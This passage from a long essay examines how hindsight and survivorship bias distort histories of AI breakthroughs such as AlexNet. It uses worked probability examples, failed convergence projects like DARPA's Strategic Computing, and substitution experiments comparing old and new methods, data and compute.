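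Li wrote her memoir about a decade after AlexNet, so her memory is open to hindsight bias. That bias would normally make her remember more confidence than she had, but she remembers doubt, which makes her account of the doubt more credible. However, people who tell success stories have a reason to exaggerate the opposition, because a success is more impressive if nobody believed in it. In her 2024 interview, Li said that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". But Lee reports that other researchers were already using her smaller collection, Caltech 101, to train and compare their systems. They evidently believed in data to some extent, if not on the scale of ImageNet.

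The CUDA figures are solid, but they are little evidence of what people expected from neural networks, because Nvidia hoped to sell its chips for many kinds of scientific computing. Investors, who had money at stake, valued the company at less than $10 billion in 2012. By the time Lee wrote, it was worth more than $3 trillion, mainly because of demand for AI chips. So investors in 2012 did not expect anything like the boom that followed. The earlier 70 percent fall in Nvidia's share price is weaker evidence, because it happened during the 2008 financial crisis, when most shares fell.

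Lee also recalls that, as a graduate student at Princeton in 2008, he took a course whose lecture and textbook left him with the impression that neural networks had become a backwater. The textbook would be better evidence than his impression, because it dates from that time and anyone can still read it.

Reviews of neural network papers from 2010 and 2011 would be better still, because the reviewers could not have known the result. The reviews need to be sampled carefully, because the hostile ones that people quote today are probably those that now look most foolish. Reviewers did not reject all such work, since one of the main vision conferences accepted a Swiss paper on deep networks before AlexNet's win.

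Hinton came closest to predicting the result, since he had promoted neural networks for decades, but general faith in a method is less specific than a forecast of a particular score by a particular year. According to Lee, Hinton himself was surprised by how well his group's speech network worked in 2009. The Swiss group's claim dates from January 2011 and depends on a large enough labelled dataset, a condition ImageNet arguably met. But the claim includes no figure for ImageNet, and the group did not enter the contest that year or the next.

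Someone will usually turn out to have been right. Suppose fifty researchers each back a different unpopular idea, and each idea independently has a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. A later historian will therefore very likely find someone who looks like a visionary, even if none of the fifty had any special foresight.

### What the surprise shows

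Li was at first incredulous at AlexNet's score. She writes that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". When Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012, LeCun stood up and called it proof, according to a book Lee cites. LeCun had worked on such networks for over twenty years, yet he apparently thought the field still needed proof.

These reactions, and the absence of deep learning from the first two contests, are good evidence that the combined effect of the three inputs was not obvious to informed people. But few of those people knew about all three. Li and Huang had each supplied one input with little thought of neural networks, and many vision researchers may not have followed the work on speech or the Swiss results. Part of the surprise therefore came from the division of knowledge among specialists. Surprise among the few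 people who knew about all three inputs would be stronger evidence that the result was hard to predict.

Surprise is also different from luck. Most people would have to guess the last digit of 222 sevens multiplied together, but the answer is always 9. Whether AlexNet's result was lucky depends on what would happen if other people tried again with similar inputs. The next year, most teams in the contest used convolutional networks and the winner's error fell to 11.7 percent, so the method's performance was not just luck. It may still have been partly luck that somebody tried it in 2012, because that depended on one student persuading another.

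### Forecasts with a date and a number

A recorded forecast avoids most problems of memory if it has a date, a measure, a deadline and a probability. It is commonly graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Fischhoff and Beyth discuss a forecaster who gave an event a 30 percent chance and, after it happened, remembers having given it 50. The real score is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, but the remembered one is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The error seems about half as large as it was, so the forecaster sees less reason to improve.

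Many public forecasts about AI are too vague to grade. Lee ends his article by saying there is "at least a chance" that scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add data and computing power, will run out of steam within a few years. No outcome could prove him wrong. One of his readers comments that artificial general intelligence will not arrive this decade. That forecast has a deadline, but people disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence.

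Andy Jones's 2020 forecast that GPT-3 would prompt projects a hundred times larger within months could be checked because it gave a size and a rough deadline. Nine months later, others could tell that his timing was off. But he gave no probability, so they can't measure how wrong he was.

Li expected too little of the 2012 contest, and Jones expected too much of the months after GPT-3. Both outcomes are easy to explain today. Someone could say that the ingredients for AlexNet were obviously ready, and that companies obviously needed more time to finance and build giant systems. People can find such explanations whether progress is faster or slower than expected, so the ease of explaining a result is no evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

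A single failed forecast proves little, because an event correctly given a 5 percent chance still happens one time in twenty. A set of forecasts is more informative. As an invented example, suppose experts gave each of ten AI milestones a 10 percent chance, and developers reached five of them by the deadline. If the milestones were independent and the probabilities were accurate, five or more successes would happen only about once in 600 times. The experts would almost certainly have underestimated progress, and anyone who later claimed that informed people had expected this progress would have to explain why the experts' written forecasts were so low.

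AI milestones are rarely independent. One new method can bring several within reach at once, as convolutional networks did when they made models better at both naming objects and drawing boxes around them. Suppose experts give each of ten milestones a 10% chance. If all ten depend on the same development, the experts have in effect made one forecast ten times, and the chance that all ten milestones are reached is also 10%. Before treating a set of resolved forecasts as proof that experts were too cautious, a reader should therefore ask how many separate developments the questions covered.

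## Counting the convergences that produced little

A forecaster who sees three inputs become available together wants to know how often such a convergence leads to a breakthrough. The forecaster can't learn this from histories of AI, which rarely mention convergences after which nothing remarkable happened. To work out the rate, we also have to count those cases and the projects that went ahead with an input missing.

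### The row that histories leave out

Suppose a historian has a complete record of 200 AI projects. In half of them, computing power, data and method had all become available together, while the rest lacked at least one.

| | All inputs available | An input missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No breakthrough | 91 | 99 | 190 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Nine of the ten breakthroughs followed a convergence, so anyone who studies breakthroughs will find a convergence behind 90 percent of them. But only nine of the 100 convergences led to a breakthrough. Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability, connects the two percentages. If P(A | B) means the chance of A when B is the case, then

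P(breakthrough | convergence) = P(convergence | breakthrough) × P(breakthrough) / P(convergence) = 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.09.

A history of breakthroughs doesn't include the share of all projects that succeeded (the 0.05) or the share that had all the inputs (the 0.5).

In this example, convergence still raises the chance of a breakthrough ninefold, from 1 to 9 percent. A funder who can support only one project should therefore choose one with all three inputs, even though it probably won't produce a breakthrough.

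The top row alone is compatible with almost any effect of convergence. In every case in the next table, nine breakthroughs came after a convergence and one came without, and only the number of failed projects varies.

| Convergences | Other projects | Success rate after a convergence | Success rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 75% | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 9% | 1% |
| 900 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
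| 1,800 | 100 | 0.5% | 1% |

With 900 convergences, having all the inputs makes no difference to the chance of success, and with 1,800 it is associated with half the chance. A historian who knew only about the ten breakthroughs would tell the same story in all four cases.

A list of successes can test the claim that breakthroughs require convergence, because a single breakthrough without one would refute it. But the list cannot show that convergences usually lead to breakthroughs.

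Choosing cases by their results can also make independent things look linked. Suppose someone rolls two dice many times and keeps only the rolls that total 11 or more. These are 5 and 6, 6 and 5, and 6 and 6, so each die averages about 5.67, compared with 3.5 over all rolls. Somebody who saw only these rolls would find two high numbers every time and might look for a common cause, although neither die affects the other. Similarly, if a breakthrough requires a high total of computing power, data and method, all three will be high in nearly every breakthrough, even if they developed independently. Finding them together in successes is therefore no evidence of a link between them, although each contributes to the result, as each die does to the total.

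The selection also creates a false pattern. In the remaining rolls, a 5 on one die always comes with a 6 on the other, as if the second die compensated for the first. A historian of breakthroughs could likewise wrongly conclude that good data compensates for an old method, because the cases with good data and a hopeless method have dropped out of the record.

### The same mistake in politics and business

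Many political scientists once argued that holding down trade unions helps poor countries grow. They had studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, where governments all kept tight control over workers. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested the idea on a much wider range of developing countries. She graded each country from 1 to 4 by how severely it restricted labour and compared the grades with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982.

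Among the East Asian countries, differences in labour repression could account for 56 percent of the differences in growth (an r² of 0.56). Across the wider range of countries, the r² fell to 0.07 and the slope was slightly negative. Some scholars had argued that the theory applies only after a country has partly industrialised, so Geddes also looked at countries at least as advanced as South Korea. The r² there was 0.01. Slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes adds that such a simple test can't disprove the theory, because other differences between the countries might hide a real effect.

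Historians of AI can come close to selecting for success without meaning to, as specialists on East Asia did. Those specialists chose their countries because they knew them, not because of their growth. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing the region was almost the same as choosing success. Someone who studies only neural networks since 2009, or only well-known projects, makes a similar choice.

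Political scientists have since refined the rule against selecting on the outcome. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on case studies, accepts that the bias is a serious problem but finds that critics often misunderstand how a study defines its outcome and which cases it should be compared with. Historians of AI also have to define the outcome and choose the comparison cases. For AlexNet, the outcome might be an error rate in a contest or a change in how a whole field worked, and the comparison might be with other image recognisers or with every AI project of the time.

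Business research has the additional problem that failures are hard to find. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes the work of Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn. Denrell tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. Brushing doesn't explain their success, but he thinks that popular advice, such as concentrating on one core business, often has no better support. Companies with failed strategies close or change course, and the information about what they tried is lost.

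Denrell got the idea at a seminar about people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most others doubted. Denrell thought that somebody would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, since a bad idea costs the most when its champion never gives up and keeps persuading others to invest.

Risk makes the problem worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 companies bet everything on an uncertain project, and ten of them earn $100 million each while the rest earn nothing. Another 100 companies play safe and earn $10 million each. Both groups earn the same on average, but the ten most profitable companies all bet everything, so someone who studied only those ten would conclude that taking the risk was the better strategy.

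Even when people know about a failure, they may describe it differently from a success. According to Krakovsky, Denrell finds that we tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly. Nvidia's spending on CUDA looks visionary today, but a critic in 2009 could have called it reckless.

### Lists of AI successes

In an Edge essay, Alexander Wissner-Gross found that the datasets behind six AI successes were much newer than the algorithms. He states that he reviewed "the most publicized AI advances" of the previous thirty years, so his list excludes datasets that led nowhere. If a hundred datasets of similar quality came out in those years and six led to a celebrated result, most new datasets would still be disappointing.

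Failed projects might also have combined new data with old algorithms just as often as successful ones. Researchers update datasets frequently and usually work with a recent one, but they use the same basic algorithms for decades. To find out whether new data made the difference, Edge would have needed the ages of the datasets in projects that failed.

*Data-Driven Breakthroughs and Future Directions in AI Infrastructure* (Yuksel and Yilmazer, 2025) reviews nine breakthroughs from 2009 to 2022 and places them in a Venn diagram of computing power, data and algorithms. It concludes that access to data was the main catalyst, and from this it projects that the next major breakthrough will probably come from better data.

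Two of their nine breakthroughs, the training of large networks on graphics chips in 2009 and the release of ImageNet, were inputs to AlexNet, which is also on the list. Counting the arrival of an input as a breakthrough makes data and computing power look important whatever happened afterwards. Some of the others are hard to assign to one circle. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned partly from millions of games against itself, so its makers used computing power to produce much of its data.

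Three overlapping circles form seven regions, and any success that owed something to at least one input fits into one of them. We would learn more from the diagram if it also included failures. If the centre, where all three circles overlap, held twenty failed projects for every successful one, a reader would draw a very different lesson. Yuksel and Yilmazer do discuss one family of methods that did badly, probabilistic graphical models, which needed too much computation and were poorly suited to graphics chips. But those methods lacked an input, so we can't learn from them how often projects fail when they have all three.

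*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a related criticism of "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that attempts to build human expertise into AI systems hold back progress. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Sutton drew his examples from chess, Go, vision and language, where they think it is unusually easy to tell a right answer from a wrong one. They contrast these with car financing, where a team of data scientists struggled even to define what their program should predict. They also mention predicting people's futures, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job, where more elaborate methods hardly improve on simple statistical formulas.

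These examples may belong in the missing row, depending on what counts as having the data. Someone could argue that no dataset contains the facts that decide a person's future, so an input was missing. A reader of the article also objected that language is far less tidy than chess. If so, AI's success with language is stronger evidence for Sutton's argument than its success with board games.

Research on algorithms offers a better model for choosing cases. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) covers 113 families of algorithms, each made up of different ways to solve one problem, such as sorting a list. A family qualified if it was discussed in any of 57 textbooks, whether or not anybody had ever improved on the first solution. On average, researchers had made 1.44 improvements per family. Some families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved enough to change how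 and where people could use them. Some survivorship bias remains because textbooks leave out problems that nobody cares about, but the rule includes families that never improved, so it was possible to calculate the 14 percent, which a study of celebrated algorithms alone could not have done.

### Filling in the missing row

To apply the same idea to convergences, we need to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on whether they succeeded. We could include every funded project whose promoters said in advance that the computing power, the methods and the data were ready to combine. A project must still count if a historian later finds that one input was not ready. Otherwise a defender of the convergence story could exclude any failure by naming something that was missing.

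The table shows four candidates. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost of the Japanese project, and *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) covers the history of the American one. The other two come from *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020).

| Project | Inputs | Scale | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982–1992) | Parallel computers, logic programming, encoded human knowledge | ¥54.15 billion ($417 million), about 100 young engineers | Computers that draw conclusions from stored knowledge | Working machines, but almost no economic effect by 1992 |
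| Strategic Computing (US, 1983–1993) | New chips, parallel computers, AI programs, encoded expert knowledge | An extra $1 billion of research money | Machines that see, understand speech and reason, for three military uses | Several useful parts, but no general machine intelligence |
| Neural-network chips (1990s) | Custom chips and existing learning methods | No consumer market to share the cost | Faster neural networks | Promising chips that did not last |
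| Google's cat recogniser (2012) | Ordinary processors, unlabelled images, a large neural network | 16,000 processor cores | Learn to recognise cats without labels | It worked, but a year later others did it with two processor cores and four graphics chips |

Only the first two come close to satisfying the rule. Their promoters listed human knowledge, written down as rules, where a modern account would list data. This could be a reason to exclude them, but in the early 1980s most AI researchers thought that this kind of knowledge was what an intelligent machine needed. We know from later events that labelled examples would work better. The chip makers had hardware and methods but no special supply of data, so their case is weaker. Google's network had all three inputs, but it was a research experiment and came with no promise of a leap.

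Strategic Computing fits best because its promoters put their claim in writing. *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan published by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, describes recent progress in fields including expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), speech recognition, computer vision, parallel computers and chip design. It says that "these separate advances can be jointly exploited" to create machines of unprecedented ability. DARPA asked for $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and expected to spend about $600 million over the first five years.

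The plan was a forecast of convergence. It showed the technologies as a pyramid, with chips near the bottom, then computer designs, then abilities such as vision and speech, and military applications near the top. Progress at each level was supposed to make the next possible. Roland and Shiman write that the technologies "seemed ripe" in the early 1980s but that the connection between them failed. They judge the individual parts as follows.

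| Part of the 1983 plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert systems | Disappointing: nobody could combine the separate techniques in one general system |
| Vision | Disappointing: no program could reliably turn millions of data points into a coherent picture |
| Speech recognition | Met or exceeded its goals |
| Understanding natural language | Met or exceeded its goals |
| Battle management for the Navy | Succeeded: two useful planning and analysis systems |
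| Pilot's associate | Delivered some useful components before its cancellation |
| Autonomous land vehicle | Cancelled, although a related university vehicle continued |

The programme counts as one failure if we judge it by its overall aim, but three of its seven parts succeeded. A list of convergences therefore needs a rule for what counts as one project. Without one, the same evidence can give a success rate of 0 or 43 percent. The whole programme is the better unit for testing convergence stories, because the plan promised that the parts would achieve more together than separately.

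The verdict also depends on whose aims the programme is judged by. Some members of Congress saw it as an answer to Japan's Fifth Generation, and Roland and Shiman say that by this standard it was a great success, because America's lead in AI grew. They also report a claim that one of its products, a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War, repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. DARPA commissioned their book but later withdrew its support and never gave the two historians full access to its records, so they relied partly on papers that former staff had kept in attics and garages.

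The Fifth Generation is harder to judge because people disagree about what it promised. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, says the public mistook the planners' long-term vision for the project's targets. He concedes that an economist would have to call the project a total failure so far, but he considers this the wrong test for basic research. As a scientist, he praises its technical results, which he says include a uniform way of designing machines and software through logic and enormous gains in speed from parallel computing. He discloses that he had worked with the project's researchers so that readers can allow for it.

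Two failures are very little evidence. If they were a random sample of convergences, they would rule out only success rates above 78 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It would take 29 failures in a row to show that fewer than one convergence in ten succeeds. The two failures are also not independent. Fear of Japan's project helped DARPA get its money, and both projects relied on encoding human knowledge as rules, so one mistaken idea could have caused both failures.

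These failed convergences are not a random sample either, since people remember them largely because they were expensive disappointments. Adding other failures from memory, such as Watson for Oncology (IBM's program for advising cancer doctors) or Universe (OpenAI's collection of games and websites for training AI agents), would not remove the bias. Projects remembered because they disappointed are selected on the outcome just as much as AlexNet is. They can show that convergences sometimes fail, but we need an unselected list to learn how often.

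### Why all the listed inputs may not be enough

Hooker explains many such failures by what she calls the Anna Karenina principle, after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, in which happy families are all alike and every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A project needs many things to go right, and any one of them can ruin it. If it has k independent requirements and each has the chance p of being met, the project succeeds with probability

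P = pᵏ.

Suppose a breakthrough has ten independent requirements, each with an 80 percent chance of being met. The chance of meeting all ten is about 11 percent. If computing power, data and method are three of the ten and are already in place, the chance rises to only 21 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a convergence of the three famous inputs can roughly double the chance of success and still usually end in failure.

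Hooker names several requirements for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s that seldom appear in convergence stories, including programming tools and a market for specialised chips. AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, which were made for logical rules and were awkward for neural networks, and good software for networks appeared only in the early 2000s. Chips designed for neural networks cost too much to develop and improve because few people would buy them. Graphics chips did not have this problem because video game players had already paid for their development.

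Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing. Its founding director wanted to follow promising research wherever it led, while his superior wanted to work backwards from military products. They never settled the disagreement, and both left in 1985. The technology may have been impossible at the time anyway, but nobody can tell how much the confusion contributed to the poor results.

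Hooker's main argument is that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. She calls this the hardware lottery. A survivor may therefore owe its success partly to luck, and some of the failures in the lower row may have been good ideas. Her example is capsule networks, a newer design for recognising images. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips, which engineers have tuned for the arithmetic of existing networks. If researchers abandon capsule networks, that alone won't prove the idea was bad.

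The weakness of this explanation is that it fits any failure. Someone who looks afterwards for a missing tool, market or type of chip will usually find one. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her examples do support a modest conclusion about forecasts, that three ready inputs are a small part of what a project needs. But to use the hardware lottery as evidence, a researcher would have to name the missing requirement before the project failed.

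### Failure or delay

Any count of failures depends on when it is made. A historian filling in the table in 2000, when most AI researchers had turned to other techniques, would probably have put neural networks in the bottom row, but would have had to move them to the top row in 2012.

The usual remedy is to set a deadline, for example by counting a convergence as a success only if a breakthrough follows within ten years of the announcement that the inputs were ready. A short deadline will miss slow successes, so it is best to report the count for several deadlines, perhaps five, ten and twenty years.

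A late success can also count against the original claim. Somebody who announced in 1989 that neural networks had everything they needed to recognise photographs would have been right about the method but wrong about the convergence. AlexNet succeeded 23 years later, using chips and image collections that were not available in 1989.

Driverless vehicles have a similar history. DARPA cancelled its autonomous land vehicle, and most accounts treat it as a failure. But the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits it with the next major advance in autonomous outdoor driving. In 2005, driverless cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA. R&D World reports that Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team, went on to start the Google project that became Waymo, which now runs driverless cars in several American cities. Narayanan and Kapoor's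 article, written before this, used self-driving cars as an example of an unfulfilled promise. The 1983 plan was a failure if judged after ten years, but a success if judged without a deadline. Neither judgment would have helped an investor in 1983 who wanted to know when to expect a result.

*Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that it would be misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, because military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field and the programme had ended only ten years earlier. Alic also compares it with the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which grew slowly for three decades before most people heard of it. In 2003 it was fair to wait before judging the programme. Now, more than thirty years after it ended, machines that see, understand speech and answer questions are common.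 But they mostly run on neural networks trained with huge amounts of data, while the planners in 1983 put their greatest hopes in expert systems. According to Roland and Shiman, a revival of interest in neural networks reached the programme in the late 1980s but faded before the programme ended.

Bibel's 1992 forecast that the Fifth Generation's economic effect would probably become enormous in the long run has aged in a similar way. Parallel computing did become enormously valuable, but the AI boom since 2012 has not come from logic programming. Others were developing parallel computers at the same time, so anyone calling the project a delayed success would have to show that it contributed to today's parallel chips.

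Survivorship bias affects delayed successes too. Neural networks are the standard example of an idea that looked dead and came back, and people often cite them to defend other ideas that have not worked yet. To know how encouraging the example is, we would need a list of all the ideas that looked dead in 2000, most of which nobody remembers. Narayanan and Kapoor report an argument that the lack of interest in neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s was prudent given the evidence at the time. Someone who declined to bet on them in 1990 could have been right about the next twenty years.

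Recent projects need separate treatment because they have not had time to succeed. Suppose a list contains twenty announced convergences, and two of them led to a breakthrough within five years. That looks like a success rate of 10 percent. But if eight of the twenty are less than five years old and still undecided, only twelve have had the full five years, and the rate among those is 17 percent. Leaving out the young cases is better than counting them as failures, but young successes must be left out too. Otherwise the count will include early successes and exclude projects of the same age that are still undecided.

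### Announcements made in advance

The best way to get an unselected list is to collect announcements. Since 2012, people have often said that some field is having, or is about to have, its "ImageNet moment", and since late 2022 they have also spoken of its "ChatGPT moment". Each claim has a date and names a field, and its author made it before knowing the outcome. A researcher could search for these phrases, list every field named, and look up what had happened in each after a fixed number of years. The search would find forgotten failures along with the successes.

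The researcher should list each field once, under its earliest announcement, because many people may announce the same moment for it. The list should also separate claims that a field has all its inputs from claims that it is still waiting for one. Davison, for example, says that robotics still lacks a store of data, so his article would begin to test the convergence story only once somebody has built that store. The researcher should search archived copies as well as live pages, because companies may delete old announcements that embarrass them.

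We can't learn much yet from claims of a "ChatGPT moment". ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so if we judge each claim after five years, the first results will be due at the end of 2027. The earliest claims of an "ImageNet moment" are already old enough to judge after five or even ten years.

Some dated claims in the literature already show what such a record would look like, although nobody drew them from a systematic search.

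| Announcement | What it expected | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 1983 | Joint advances would produce a new generation of machine intelligence within about a decade | Three of seven parts succeeded, but not the whole |
| Edge, 2016 | Existing methods and hardware might need only the right data to pass exams or write long works within a few years | Machines now do well in exams, but with newer methods and much more computing power |
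| Andy Jones, 2020 | GPT-3 would prompt projects a hundred times larger within months | Nobody had publicised one close to that size nine months later |
| Yuksel and Yilmazer, 2025 | The next major breakthrough would probably come from better data | Open, with no deadline |

None of the first three predictions came true as written, though something important in each did happen. Four entries are more useful for working out how to score announcements than for estimating how often they succeed. It helps to record the predicted result, the date and the explanation separately, because an announcer can be right about one and wrong about another.

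A list of announcements would also miss some real convergences, such as AlexNet, because nobody publicly announced before the 2012 contest that image recognition was about to make a leap. The success rate of announced convergences could be lower than the overall rate if people mostly announce breakthroughs to raise money, or higher if they announce them only when the evidence is already strong. It is still the right rate for a reader judging a new announcement.

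In the 2016 forecast, Edge suggested that researchers might already have the algorithms and the hardware and lack only the data. The Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, appeared a year later. Yuksel and Yilmazer describe it as a way to learn from huge datasets far more efficiently. The machines that now pass exams use this newer design, so their success does not confirm that the 2016 algorithms would have been enough. It does not refute the idea either, because an older network with the same data and enough computing power might also have passed. To find out, somebody would have to train the older network on the newer data and test it.

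## Testing the inputs by changing one at a time

A historian of AlexNet can compare the years before 2012 with the autumn of that year, when one team combined a deep network, graphics chips and ImageNet. But three inputs, each old or new, can be combined in eight ways. To learn whether each input was necessary, we also need results for combinations nobody tried at the time, such as AlexNet trained on an image collection from 2005. Researchers can produce some of these results today with a substitution test, in which they rerun a system with one input changed to an older or newer version and the others unchanged.

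The test needs a threshold, because almost any change makes a finished system a little worse. For the claim that graphics chips were necessary to win the 2012 ImageNet contest, the threshold is the next-best team's error rate of 26.2 percent. A version of AlexNet trained without graphics chips would refute the claim if its error rate were lower than that.

### Two inputs and four results

Suppose researchers test a program that answers exam questions, using an old and a new method, each with a small and a large computing budget. The table gives the share of correct answers in each case, using invented numbers.

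| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10% | 30% |
| New method | 20% | 60% |

The new method alone adds 10 points and the large budget alone adds 20, but the two together add 50. Inputs are complements on a given measure if the gain from both together exceeds the sum of the separate gains. The excess, called the interaction, is

both new − new method only − large budget only + both old = 60 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 20.

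If the interaction is negative, the inputs are partial substitutes, which means that each does some of the other's work.

The answer changes if we multiply gains instead of adding them. The new method doubles the score on either budget, and the large budget triples it with either method. Together they multiply it by six, the product of the separate gains, so the inputs are independent by multiplication. If the best score were 50 percent instead of 60, they would be complements by addition (a gain of 40 points, when the separate gains add up to 30) and partial substitutes by multiplication (a factor of five, when the separate factors multiply to six). Researchers usually multiply when they express gains as savings, such as needing a third of the computing power, and add when they count points on a test. Either can be reasonable, but a claim that two inputs are complements is hard to interpret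 without knowing which one it uses.

An interaction also means that the credit can be divided in more than one way. The new method adds 10 of the 50 points if it comes before the large budget and 30 if it comes after, so its share of the progress is either 20 or 60 percent.

### Taking parts out of AlexNet

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several parts of AlexNet by leaving them out or replacing them with something simpler. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the error. The top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong.

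| Change | Added top-1 error | Added top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many filters in each convolutional layer, so that the network fits on one graphics card | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| No response normalization, which dampens a neuron when its neighbours are very active | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| No overlap between the small regions that the network summarises | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| No random changes to the colours of the training images | over 1 | not reported |
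| One middle layer removed | about 2 | not reported |

On the 2010 test images, a version for one card would have had a top-5 error of about 18.2 percent instead of 17.0. That is still far below the 25.7 percent of the best earlier method, so the second card was not necessary for a large lead. Adding all three reported top-5 losses raises the error only to 19.7 percent. Ordinary revision mattered about as much as any of these parts. In the abstract on the conference's website, apparently from an earlier draft, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 18.9 percent, 1.9 points worse than in the final paper.

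These tests don't settle whether AlexNet needed all three inputs. Nearly all of them change the method, and none changes the number of photographs. The team gave no error rate for a version without dropout, writing only that the network substantially overfits without it, meaning that it memorises its training images. We can't tell from the paper whether AlexNet would still have won without dropout.

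### A digit reader from 1989 with later methods

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It had 9,760 adjustable weights and was trained on 7,291 images. The original training took three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's laptop did it in about 90 seconds. The original images are apparently lost, so he shrank digits from the later MNIST collection to the old size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the original paper.

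He then kept the network's size and data the same but used later methods. He changed the loss function and the optimizer, shifted the images slightly at random, and added dropout and rectified units. In a separate test, he kept the 1989 method and used about seven times as many digits. Finally, he combined the later methods with the larger dataset. The table gives the number of misread digits.

| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
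|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 82 | 54 |
| Later methods | 32 | 24 |

Later methods alone removed 50 mistakes, and more data alone removed 28. If these gains added up, both together would have left only 4 mistakes, but they left 24, so by this measure method and data were partial substitutes. They look nearly independent if we instead multiply the shares of mistakes that each left. Later methods left 39 percent and more data left 66 percent, which predicts 21 remaining mistakes. With so few mistakes, chance could easily explain the difference between 21 and 24.

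We would expect some overlap, because shifting the images, adding dropout and having more images all reduce overfitting. For this small task, better methods could more than make up for a lack of data. This is not what we would expect if a new method were useless until the data arrived.

The comparison is imperfect because the later methods needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three on the 1989 workstation. However, Karpathy found that longer training alone made little difference to the original network.

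He also found that a part's value depends on the system around it. Replacing only the old neurons with rectified units brought no substantial gain, although the Toronto team had valued them highly. A miniature image Transformer did worse than the old convolutional design. He observed that other later inventions become relevant only in much larger networks. A substitution test on a tiny system can therefore fail to show what an invention is good for.

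### More images for larger networks

In the five years after AlexNet, researchers built much larger networks and used faster chips, but they still trained on about a million ImageNet photographs. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of more data using an internal Google collection of 300 million images. Software had labelled the images, and about 20 percent of the labels were wrong.

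In one study, performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase in data added roughly the same number of points. Such a curve has no threshold at which the data suddenly becomes sufficient, which makes it hard to defend any exact number of images as necessary. The relation could differ, though, for collections as small as those before ImageNet.

The gain from the extra data also depended on the network. In a test of finding objects in pictures, the extra data added 1.87 percentage points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. Measured in percentage points, data and network size were therefore complements. An earlier group had trained on 100 million photographs from the website Flickr and found that performance levelled off. Sun and colleagues suspect that this was mainly because the group used older networks such as AlexNet, though they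 also mention the messier labels on the Flickr photographs. If they are right, someone who tested more data only on AlexNet, the 2012 network, would have wrongly concluded that data no longer mattered.

A 101-layer network trained first on 300 million images and then on ImageNet named the right object on its first guess 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent for one trained on ImageNet alone. The first network also trained for about eight times as many steps, so the experiment changed the amount of computation along with the data. This problem is hard to avoid because a larger collection is of little use if the network has no time to learn from it. A researcher who holds the amount of computation fixed is testing whether more data helps without more training.

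### Methods that gain more at large scale

The most direct current evidence that method and computing power are complements comes from language models. An earlier study compared published models and estimated that, because of better methods, a developer in 2023 needed only 1/22,000 of the calculations required in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the source of this gain by training small models with old and new methods.

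The main comparison was between the Transformer, introduced in 2017, and the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. The researchers trained both at a range of sizes and measured how well each predicted the next piece of text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level.

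The reason is that the Transformer's error falls faster as the budget grows. After subtracting the error that no model can avoid, they fitted curves of the form

Transformer error = A × C^(−0.093), LSTM error = B × C^(−0.067),

where C is the number of calculations in training, and A and B are constants. If we ask how much computing power each network needs for the same error, the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, with C as the LSTM's budget. Each time that budget grows tenfold, the advantage nearly doubles. If method and computing power were independent by multiplication, the advantage would stay the same at every budget. They are therefore complements even on this stricter test.

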